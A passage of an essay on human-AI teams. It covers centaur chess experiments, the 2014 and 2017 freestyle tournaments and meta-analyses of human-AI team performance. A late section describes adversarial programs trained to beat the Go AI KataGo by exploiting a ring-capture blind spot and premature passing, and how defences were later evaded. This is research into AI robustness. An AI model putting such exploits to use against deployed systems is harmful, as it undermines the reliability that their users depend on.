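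Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) formalize this last point in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*. Once the partners' errors coincide too often, no rule that combines their answers based on each partner's confidence can beat the better partner. Their formula for the cut-off is exact only for partners who do barely better than guessing, so it gives no usable number for chess. The result also doesn't cover discussions that produce an answer neither partner had at the start. Freestyle players did something similar when they stepped an engine through a line until it found a new move.

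### A centaur made of two networks

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tested the problem of recognition in chess itself. The human in a centaur team forms an opinion about the best move, then decides whether to follow that opinion or the engine's. Shoresh and Loewenstein gave these two jobs to different programs.

Maia, a neural network that learned chess only from human games, stood in for the human. The version in the experiment plays at about 1900 Elo, the level of a strong club player. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither network searched ahead. If both proposed the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The opponent was Stockfish at its shallowest search depth. Each team played 1,000 games, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black,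 and its score was the share of points it won.

The partners in the first team were almost equal in strength. The last column below shows each team's advantage over Maia, the better partner, converted to Elo points.

| Who chose the moves | Score | Team edge in Elo (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | – |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | – |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 | +55 |
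| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 | +71 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +310 |

Picking between the proposals at random gave a score between those of Maia and Leela, so mixing two styles of play gave no advantage without choosing well between them.

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which rated the moves proposed by Maia and Leela and picked the higher-rated one. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent by playing its own moves. When it could only choose between Maia's and Leela's moves, the team did no better than about even with the opponent, and deeper search hardly helped.

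Shoresh and Loewenstein blame the "curse of knowledge". The expert rates each move as though an expert will play the rest of the game. For example, it might approve a sacrifice that wins only if ten precise moves follow, which Maia or Leela would then have to propose. An expert that knows the best move in a position may therefore still not know which partner to trust there.

The trained manager began with no knowledge of chess. It received only the position, not the two proposed moves, and chose which partner to follow. To train it, the researchers took positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game on from each proposed move and recorded which turned out better. The manager outscored the expert by a margin unlikely to be due to luck.

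The manager's choices were hard to explain. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, looking at features such as material, pawn structure and the number of legal moves, and every difference was small. A simple weighted sum of the features chose the same partner every time and gave no advantage. A deep network using the same features scored 0.47, so they were informative, but only in complicated combinations. ZackS's players could learn what kinds of position Shredder and Fritz misjudged, but a human would have found no such rule of thumb for choosing between Maia and Leela.

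The trained manager learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a centaur needs at least a little knowledge of the game, even though Krakowski and colleagues found that being better at ordinary chess didn't help. The inference is tentative because a network's weights are only indirect evidence of how it decides.

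### When one partner is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then made the teammates unequal in strength by pairing the same Maia with three successively stronger Leela networks. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about half the points.

In the least uneven team, both managers still had an edge, though the trained manager's was small and the expert manager now did better. In the two more uneven teams, neither had an edge. The expert in these games was the same version of Stockfish as the opponent but searched more deeply, so even a judge stronger than the opponent could gain nothing useful from Maia.

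The oracle, however, kept a considerable edge in every team, and it followed the weaker partner less often than the other managers did. Maia's useful contributions seem to have been a few decisive moves that only the oracle could identify. Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that part of this pattern may come from the way the oracle worked.

At each disagreement, the oracle played the game on from both proposed moves, with the stronger partner making all the team's later moves and an exact copy of the opponent replying. It then returned to the original position and chose the move that had led to the better result. Because it followed only one continuation from each move, an ideal manager with the same information could have scored higher.

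The oracle knew how its opponent would answer every move, which no player at a board can know, so it could pick an objectively poor move that this opponent happened to mishandle. Any second adviser might have given it part of the same advantage, since two proposals offer two chances to find a line that the opponent gets wrong. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not compare Maia with a second machine network in the same role, so it is unclear how much of the oracle's edge came from human-like judgement. The oracle's score shows that the proposals included good moves, but not that anyone could have recognised them during a game.

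The experiment also left out much of what human centaurs did, and to that extent it understates what people can contribute. Maia couldn't spend half an hour on a critical move or prepare an opening for the next opponent, and it couldn't direct Leela's search because Leela played without one. Shoresh and Loewenstein accept that the freestyle players probably used more sophisticated methods than choosing between two proposed moves.

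In other respects, the experimental teams had advantages that human centaurs lack. The expert manager was far stronger than the club player whose judgement it was sorting, whereas a human centaur has to do both jobs. The programs never got tired or put a piece on the wrong square, and the trained manager could practise on huge numbers of games with the same partner and opponent. The results are good evidence that choosing between partners gets harder as the gap between them grows, but they don't show how large a gap would eliminate a real team's edge.

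### Few chances to improve, many to spoil

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a human who is much weaker than the engine as an "asymmetric error channel". As the engine improves, the human has fewer chances to correct its moves but can still replace good ones with worse ones. If the engine errs in 0.1 per cent of positions, the human could spoil 999 good moves for every bad one he or she could correct. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue for this effect but did not measure it. The harm in practice depends on how often the human intervenes, and someone who knows the odds can choose not to intervene.

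Ciancarini and Pareschi also limit the claim to individual choices, such as which move to play. They expect people to stay useful longer in setting objectives, selecting tools, interpreting results and handling exceptions. In freestyle chess, this kind of work included choosing the engine, buying the hardware and building the opening book, and people did all of this for unattended engines too.

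## How and when the advantage ended in chess

When the PAL/CSS tournaments ended in 2008, a good centaur still had some advantage over an engine playing alone. Freestyle chess then stagnated for several years. By 2014, when the next event with a big prize took place, the players' engines were much stronger.

### Engine strength after 2008

Rybka led the field in 2008, and its third version, released that August, was a big improvement. By 2011 Komodo had caught up with it, and Houdini and the free program Stockfish joined them at the top. The title of the Thoresen engine competition (TCEC), which some people treat as the world championship for engines, passed from Houdini to Komodo, then to Stockfish and back to Komodo, within about eighteen months (Regan 2014, *The New Chess World Champion*).

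TCEC's ratings give a rough idea of how quickly engines improved. In April 2014, Stockfish was rated 3133, Komodo 3131 and Rybka 3076, according to Chessdom (2014). Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that three seasons later no engine on the TCEC list was above 3230, so the top rating had risen by less than 100 points. These ratings come only from games between engines, so they are not comparable with human or centaur ratings.

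The gains from faster hardware were also shrinking. Regan estimated that doubling an engine's speed added about 30 Elo points in 2014, compared with about 50 a decade earlier. Doubling the number of processor cores gave only 60 to 65 per cent of that benefit. Better software could make up for much slower hardware. In one experiment that Regan cites, an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on a machine fifty times faster.

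Some of the improvement was in the kind of judgement people had supplied in 2005. A well-known set of 24 test positions from 1982 has twelve on tactics and twelve on strategy, mostly pawn structure. Its authors thought one of the strategic positions was the hardest in the set. Stockfish 8, running on an eight-year-old PC, settled on the right move in that position within 20 seconds.

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level, and it beat Stockfish convincingly even though Stockfish examined 900 times as many positions. In 2020 Stockfish's own developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. In a forum thread on the *14th ACCA World Computer Rapid Chess Championships*, the programmer of an engine called Nightmare wrote that engines with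 handwritten evaluation instead of a neural network now fell somewhat behind.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The Freestyle Battle ran from February to April 2014 on the InfinityChess server, with $20,000 in prizes. Its director, Nickel (2014), describes the event in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. Thirty invited players each played all the others once, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play unattended. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine mostly did, and only two never did.

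Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and unattended engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 53.5 to 42.5 and an advantage of about 40 Elo points. But they had White in 54 of those games, and they scored 65 per cent with White and only 44 per cent with Black. Weighting the two colours equally reduces the advantage to about 30 points, roughly one and a half times what luck would typically produce. No count for the whole event seems to have been published.

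The engines did not all fare alike:

| Unattended engine | Games against centaurs | Engine wins | Draws | Engine losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 44% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 31% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with far more cores than most players had. The centaurs only broke even against it, so their entire lead came from games against the other engines. Thirty games are too few to prove that Cryptic was better than Stockfish, but the result is what one would expect if hardware could replace the human.

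Hardware may also have helped the centaurs. Most entrants had two PCs for analysis, and a centaur could use both during a game. The runner-up, Alvin Alcala, used machines with 6, 8, 16 and 24 cores, at least some of them rented remotely, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014). If doubling the speed was worth about 30 Elo points, a second machine might account for the centaurs' entire gain. It probably doesn't, because two PCs looking at different moves don't equal one PC running twice as fast, but the 2014 results can't rule it out.

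Intagrand, a centaur team of four led by Anson Williams, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point ahead of Alcala (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). It is unclear how well this result reflects the quality of their chess. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Juan Molina, a Spanish entrant who finished sixth, lists 15 games, out of 435, in which a mouse slip, mistyped move, engine bug or similar accident decided or distorted the result. After allowing for these, he put the top two only 20 to 30 Elo points ahead of third place. He thought the way to finish high was to beat the weakest entrants mercilessly.

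### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

In spring 2017 InfinityChess held another $20,000 tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, which attracted about 80 entrants. Seven of the top eight from 2014 came back. Five of them played all or nearly all their games as centaurs, while the other two, including Molina, mostly let an engine play on its own.

Molina compiled the best surviving record after about 20 rounds and posted it under his playing name, Ozymandias, in a forum thread, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias and Steamhammer). He dropped forfeited games and counted some wins as draws if they came from a mouse slip or a lost connection. Two entrants marked as unattended engines, Zor and Soloman, had 11.5 points from 20 games, while the best centaurs had 11.

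Across the whole list, centaurs scored 209.5 points from 425 games (49.3 per cent), and unattended engines scored 534.5 from 1,063 (50.3 per cent). Games within a group always average 50 per cent, so the centaurs must have finished three points below even in their games against the engines. The tournament paired players with similar scores, which pulls everyone towards 50 per cent, but Molina's performance ratings allow for the strength of the opposition. Weighted by games played, the centaurs' average performance rating was about three rating points higher than the engines'.

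Weak centaurs could have lowered those averages enough to obscure strong ones. Two centaurs, Sunnytown and Olivierevan, lost so often that without them the group would have been slightly above even. But the best centaurs showed no sign of an advantage either. Among entrants with at least 15 games of one kind, the five best centaurs and the five best unattended engines had the same average rating, 2581. That comparison slightly favours the engines, since there were more of them to pick from. Still, an advantage of 30 Elo points would probably have been visible in these figures.

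The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. Molina checked how long players had taken over their moves, found eight games that the official database had labelled with the wrong mode of play, and corrected them in his list. He says the organiser removed every centaur label from the database the day after he pointed out the errors. He also objected when the organisers "clarified" the tie-break rule during the event, which he regarded as a change in Zor's favour. Molina was competing for the prizes himself, so his version of these disputes needs some caution, but his list remains the only detailed comparison of the two groups. Thomas A. Anderson, who played all his listed games as a centaur, finished third and missed a higher place only on tie-break, as he complained in a post that Ozymandias quotes in *$20,000 ICUC*.

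### What people could still do

The strongest case for the human rests on particular kinds of position. In 2014 Alcala faced an unattended engine called Akhtar, which had already lost once in the French Defence. He steered for the same closed pawn structure because, he explained, engines did not normally play it well. Akhtar departed from the earlier game at move 15, but the plan still worked. Alcala spent thirty moves improving his pieces behind the locked pawns before he broke through. Ang's profile ends by saying that man plus machine would still beat machine, though this might change. Three years later Akhtar, again unattended, had a performance rating of 2568, compared with 2531 for Alcala in his games as a centaur.

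A game between two centaurs in round 9 of the same event shows what a person could add and how easily he could miss the chance. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a queen check that won by force, but the win depended on a quiet rook sacrifice whose point became clear about ten moves later. Several engines rated the check as no better than a draw, so Günes trusted them and exchanged into an equal endgame. His opponent, watching Komodo's analysis while he waited, had noticed how strong the check was.

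Nickel tested the position afterwards on an ordinary four-core PC. Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the winning move first, and Stockfish took three. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Guiding the search therefore saved roughly two and a half minutes, which matters a lot with 90 minutes for the whole game but matters less as computers get faster and Stockfish improves.

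By 2017 the exceptions were narrower. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a large opening book called Cerebellum, wrote in the players' post-mortem in *$20,000 ICUC* that further calculation could solve the problems in every opening he had come across for about a year and a half. He excepted very closed positions, fortresses (positions that the weaker side can hold because the stronger side has no way in) and some endgames that engines misjudged, but none of these came up often enough to affect results much. He thought most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from errors in opening books or from playing someone with a weak engine or slow hardware.

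Another entrant, an active correspondence player, disagreed. He said he had played better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and choose an aggressive move when several engines differed and he sensed an attack. Molina replied that both of his wins owed much to poor opening moves by the other side. Molina accepted that a centaur played better than an engine, but thought the difference was so small that playing as one was now a matter of style.

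### When nearly every game is a draw

Centaurs might score no better than engines because the human contributes nothing, or because both sides already play so well that the human's contribution rarely changes the result.

Suppose a centaur plays a long match against its own engine and draws 98 per cent of the games, wins 1.5 per cent and loses 0.5 per cent. Its average score is

0.015 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.505

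which corresponds to an advantage of about 3.5 Elo points. The result of a single game varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.07. For the surplus of 0.005 to equal two standard errors, the match would need

n = (2 × 0.0705 / 0.005)² ≈ 800 games.

In 800 games the centaur could expect 12 wins and 4 losses. Even over that many games, chance would leave its lead short of two standard errors about half the time. Each player in the 2014 event had 29 games, so one centaur would need about 27 such tournaments to play 800. It would still be expected to win three of every four decisive games. Whether its advantage is negligible depends on whether one cares about the average score or the share of decisive games won.

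Draws also put a ceiling on ratings. Regan argues that if an engine can draw a share d of its games against any opponent whatever, no opponent can average more than 1 − d/2 against it. The most that anyone's rating could exceed the engine's is therefore

x = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

In 2014 Regan guessed that Komodo and Stockfish might already be able to draw one game in five against any opponent. If so, no player could be rated more than about 380 points above them. Komodo was rated near 3300 on several lists, so the highest possible rating would be just under 3700. If an engine could draw 98 per cent of its games against any opponent, the maximum lead over it would be 7 points. A perfect player, a centaur and an engine would then have almost the same rating.

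The share of draws was already rising. It was about 67 per cent overall in the 2014 event and 72.5 per cent in games between centaurs, and Molina put it at 89 per cent in the 2017 event. The players blamed well-analysed openings such as the Marshall Attack, in which Black gives up a pawn for active play and which, by 2017, reliably led to a draw.

AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish in December 2017 is evidence that the ceiling on playing strength cannot fully explain that spring's results. If Stockfish had been playing almost perfectly in the spring, nothing could have beaten it convincingly in December. Better moves were available, but people working with Stockfish had not found enough of them to improve their scores. The comparison is indirect, because a freestyle player could play the Marshall Attack and make it hard for any opponent to win.

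To reduce the number of draws, Zipproth suggested that players start from set openings such as the King's Gambit, which are risky but not lost, and play each with both colours. This would also help to separate the two explanations. If centaurs outscored unattended engines, a real human contribution had been hidden by the draws; otherwise, it had probably gone.

Correspondence chess gives people their best chance to add something to an engine's play, because they have days for a single move. The ICCF permits engines, although *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* mentions that even finalists in ICCF championships saw "shades-of-grey" in the practice. Correspondence chess also has a problem with draws, and players were already comparing freestyle's draw problem to it in 2017. But a draw doesn't show whether the two players analysed the game carefully or just copied their engines' moves.

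Correspondence results could still help show whether a player's judgement adds anything to the engine. If many entrants simply copy an engine, a player who wins more often than the rest over hundreds of games, on similar hardware, must be doing something more than copying. But before crediting that player's judgement, one would have to exclude wins due to clerical errors, withdrawals and opponents' outdated software. Molina's experience with 435 freestyle games suggests that such wins could easily be a large part of the few decisive results.

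### A program that chooses between engines

One of the human's jobs in centaur chess was to decide which engine to trust when two disagreed. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, published on Marginal Revolution in 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that programs could now do this too. He wrote that for years engines had been so strong that nobody gained by switching between them. Then AlphaZero, which worked on quite different principles from Stockfish, made the question of which program to trust interesting again.

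Cowen was writing about work at DeepMind by Tom Zahavy and colleagues. They built a team of up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. When one approach stopped working, the system turned to another. According to the press account Cowen quotes, the combined system played better than AlphaZero alone. It also did better on puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose, which conventional engines misjudge. The best known of these is a fortress, a position in which one side has a huge material advantage that most people can see is useless.

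DeepMind's result matters for the human's place in the team because it covers two of the last things people were good at, judging fortresses and knowing when to ask for a second opinion. It is also more encouraging for machine teams than Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment, in which combining two programs stopped helping once one was much stronger than the other. DeepMind's players were variants of the same strong program, so none had a weak partner.

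The result does not show that a program chooses better than a person would, because DeepMind compared its team with AlphaZero alone and did not test a human as the selector. Centaurs also did more than choose between engines, though Cowen's post comes close to defining them that way. Freestyle players prepared for opponents, managed the clock and guided the search. Software or opening books had already taken over some of those jobs, but the DeepMind work is evidence only about choosing between engines.

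### The proposed end dates

Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, had already given the most definite date for the end of the centaur. *The Age of the Centaur is Over*, written when DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017, declared that the human now added "absolutely nothing" to a man-machine team. The evidence was a match between AlphaZero and another engine, Stockfish. Neither had a human partner, so AlphaZero's victory didn't show that a person would have been no help to it.

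The same post quotes a chess commentary that contains a better argument for that date. Engines of the time had safeguards to keep them out of blocked positions, which they handled poorly. AlphaZero had no such difficulty and seemed to have an advantage in them. Alcala had beaten Akhtar in blocked positions, and they were among the few exceptions that Zipproth still allowed in 2017. If neural networks handled them as well as the commentary suggests, AlphaZero, and later the neural version of Stockfish, removed one of the last known weaknesses that a person could exploit.

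The advantage had become too small to detect before AlphaZero was announced. The centaurs' edge was roughly 100 Elo points in 2007, in the last PAL/CSS final with usable figures, about 30 in 2014, and about zero in spring 2017, more than six months before the announcement. Each figure is uncertain, and the events differed in who entered and how the organisers paired them, but the order fits a gradual decline. For freestyle games lasting a few hours, the most defensible date for the end of the advantage is between 2014 and 2017.

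Others argue that the centaur era lasted barely a decade, and would have looked even shorter if regular tournaments had continued after 2008. This is possible, because there was no major event for six years, and the advantage could have fallen faster than two measurements so far apart suggest. The 2014 figure is also compatible with zero advantage.

The most serious objection to all these dates is that nobody ran a controlled test, in which one strong centaur and one engine would have the same hardware, opening book and time, and would play enough games to detect a small difference. The freestyle events controlled only the time. InfinityChess later suspended its server, so its players could not repeat the 2017 comparison there with the engines of the 2020s. The claim that a centaur is now worse than its engine also goes beyond the evidence. No tournament showed good centaurs doing reliably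 worse, and the arguments for harm depend on players overriding the engine more often than sensible players would.

One reply to the objection is that the test should equalise cost instead of hardware. By that standard, it was doubtful well before 2017 that adding a human was worthwhile. An edge of 30 Elo points in 2014 was worth about as much as doubling an engine's speed, or perhaps tripling its cores, and Cryptic's even score on big machines is consistent with that. Hiring a skilled operator for 29 evenings would have cost more than buying a second PC in most countries.

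It is less clear how much extra hardware human judgement was worth in later years, because neither improves results much once play is nearly free of errors. Nickel had already noticed in 2014 that ordinary four-core machines were playing many endgames without error, which left a bigger machine no mistakes to exploit. Once two PCs draw with one PC nearly every time, a test at equal cost would need as many hundreds of games as a test on equal hardware.

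## The same comparison in other fields

In freestyle chess, teams kept an advantage over engines playing alone for years after engines had become far stronger than most of the people using them. This is unusual, because in other fields where researchers have scored humans, AI and teams on the same task, when the AI is the stronger partner, the team usually does worse than the AI alone.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several conditions.

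They used Hedges' g to compare tasks with different scoring systems. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points between the averages.

The average augmentation was 0.64, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 0.74. The average team edge was −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On the 10-point test, AI would raise a person's score by about 6 points, but the team would still score about 2 points below the better partner alone.

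Part of that deficit could be an artefact. Researchers identify the better partner from the same noisy scores they then compare with the team's, so they tend to pick a partner who got lucky. But the effect is small. With 50 people working alone and an AI of exactly equal ability, it would lower the measured team edge by only about 0.06.

The average also hides a lot of variation:

| Experiments | Team edge (g) | 95% interval |
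|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review was real or fake. In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Results for the two types of task differed by more than chance would explain, but only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to show that teams had an advantage in them. The difference between the last two rows is much larger and is the best-supported result in the meta-analysis.

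### Reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues describe results from Cabrera and colleagues that show the reversal across different classification tasks, with nearly everything else held constant. The experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. Participants saw each case with the AI's answer, and some also read a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two of the tasks.

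| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Team edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

A study that left out the AI-alone score would have concluded that the AI was more useful for reviews than for birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The scores fit this explanation. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78 per cent of the reviews and their own judgement on the rest would also score 69, so the review teams showed no sign that they could tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Random mixing can't explain the bird teams' score, because it would give a score between 73 and 81.

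The review teams had plenty of room to improve, because at least one partner was right about 88 per cent of the time if their errors were unrelated. But the participants' 55 per cent accuracy is barely better than tossing a coin, so when a participant was right and the AI wrong, it was mostly luck, and the participant had no way of knowing. On the same assumption, at least one partner would have been right about 95 per cent of the time with the birds, and the teams came close to that.

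In medical diagnosis, as with the hotel reviews, a human-AI team can do worse than the AI alone. In the colonoscopy study discussed earlier, the override rates imply that the doctors were right about 79 per cent of the time with the AI's help, against 83 per cent for the AI alone. The doctors were judging images from their own field, but people can be good at a task without knowing when a particular AI is wrong, so professional training does not guarantee that a team will beat the AI.

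### Practice with the AI

The best freestyle teams did better than engines playing alone, even though, on this evidence, freestyle teams should have done worse because the weaker partner had the final say on every move.

The obvious difference is experience. Players such as Stephen and Nielsen knew their engines well before they won, while participants in experiments typically use the AI for the first time on the day of the experiment. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see what chance people had to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice, about 30 cases and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions.

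The average team edge was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its answers. There, the edge was −0.31 without feedback (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11) and +0.30 with it (−0.18 to +0.48). An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people later learn it was wrong.

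This is suggestive, but only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both explanations and feedback. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics recorded in the 2024 meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change.

What people learn also matters. In three studies with results for individual cases, participants learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals. This removes the loss from overruling a better AI, but someone who learns only to agree with it ends up with a team edge of zero. Freestyle players had learned something harder: where a particular engine was likely to be wrong. By 2017 even that no longer produced a measurable advantage, though many of the entrants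 had years of practice. Learning can probably extend a centaur period, but the chess results give no reason to think it can do so indefinitely.

### Generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were classifiers and other predictive models, not the generative AI that people now use to write text and code. The losses might also be temporary. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

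The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), combining 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier set. Augmentation averaged 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). The average team edge was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the results are not evidence that teams have got worse, but they make it unlikely that the losses were limited to older AI.

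AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company audit a further sample. That model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked, although two models could make the same mistake. The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, and because publication takes time, many of the AI systems tested must have been older than those in use by 2026.

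Only 54 of the 451 experiments, about one in eight, reported how the AI did alone, so the averages for augmentation and team edge come from largely different experiments. The three-way comparison is nearly as rare here as Ciancarini and Pareschi found it to be in chess.

The new analysis found that teams beat humans alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the human was. This weakens the pattern from 2024, because the large gain that stronger humans got from working with older AI does not seem to have carried over fully to generative AI. One reason may be that people can quickly compare a classifier's answer with their own, whereas a draft or a long answer takes work to check, but the analysis did not test this.

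Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 set, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance. Their average edge was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, too wide to show whether these teams had an edge at all. The 2026 analysis found a clearer association between dividing the work and a better team edge. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because they examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons. It fits the accounts of freestyle chess, in which the best players spent more effort preparing openings and directing the search than second-guessing individual moves.

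### Go

Go programs overtook people quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional for the first time in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. Any period in which strong players and programs were well matched lasted about two years. ELF OpenGo later won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, is stronger still. These matches set people against programs, so they don't show when a team would have stopped beating a program alone. But it is hard to see what a professional could have added to KataGo in an ordinary game.

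*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes unusual games between KataGo and an adversary, a program trained solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this completely. The second adversary, trained against a KataGo with that rule, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games with the rule switched off and KataGo examining 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50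 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would make the adversary about 620 points stronger, yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. Elo rates each player with a single number, but no set of ratings can fit these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Whether the human or KataGo is the stronger partner in a team therefore depends on the opponent.

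People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

A human partner might not have saved KataGo, even though a person watching the game could see that the ring was in danger and the defence is simple enough to explain to a novice. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A partner who had sensibly learned to trust the program would have had to overrule it despite that estimate. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their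 program found it.

A partner's value depends on how often opponents use the attack. Suppose one opponent in a hundred uses it and KataGo loses nearly all those games. A partner who always rescued the ring would save about one game in every hundred, but would cancel that gain by turning a win into a loss in one of the other 99. The best partner would intervene only when a ring appeared, and so would add nothing against opponents who never use the attack.

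KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained it further until it was winning again, taking 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

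- KataGo's own extra training continued into 2024, with more positions. A new version of the ring attack still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even when it examined 65,536 positions a move. Against an earlier network, another adversary won 91 per cent at 512 positions with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.
- They put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successively updated adversaries. It learned to beat all the earlier ones, but a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions a move.
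- They built a go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design was to blame. It also fell to ring attacks, although *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman.

To a person, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend against rings in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

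Chess had milder versions of this, such as Alcala's win over Akhtar, but there the human was looking for a weakness in the opponent's engine. Protecting one's own engine from such an attack is a different job, and it can remain valuable after the human no longer improves the average move, but only if someone is attacking.

### What predicts a team edge

Relative strength is the most reliable predictor, at least for older AI systems and tasks where a human makes the final decision. The bird and review results suggest that this is partly because people who know a subject well can tell when the AI is wrong about it. Freestyle chess shows that the human doesn't have to be stronger overall, as long as they know or do something the engine can't match. Practice and a sensible division of work probably help for the same reason, but the evidence for both is correlational.

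Journals might prefer studies in which AI helped. Both meta-analyses found signs of this publication bias for augmentation, where smaller studies reported larger benefits, but neither found clear signs of it for the team edge. Any preference for successful teams would have inflated the average edge, so it could not explain a negative result.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes in the 2024 set came from decision tasks, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The person could therefore easily overrule a good answer but had few chances to contribute in other ways. The requirement for three scores also excludes any task that one partner cannot do alone, and those may be the tasks where a team is most useful. The averages are fair evidence about people checking an AI's answers,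 but much weaker evidence about people who set the AI's task or do a separate part of the work.

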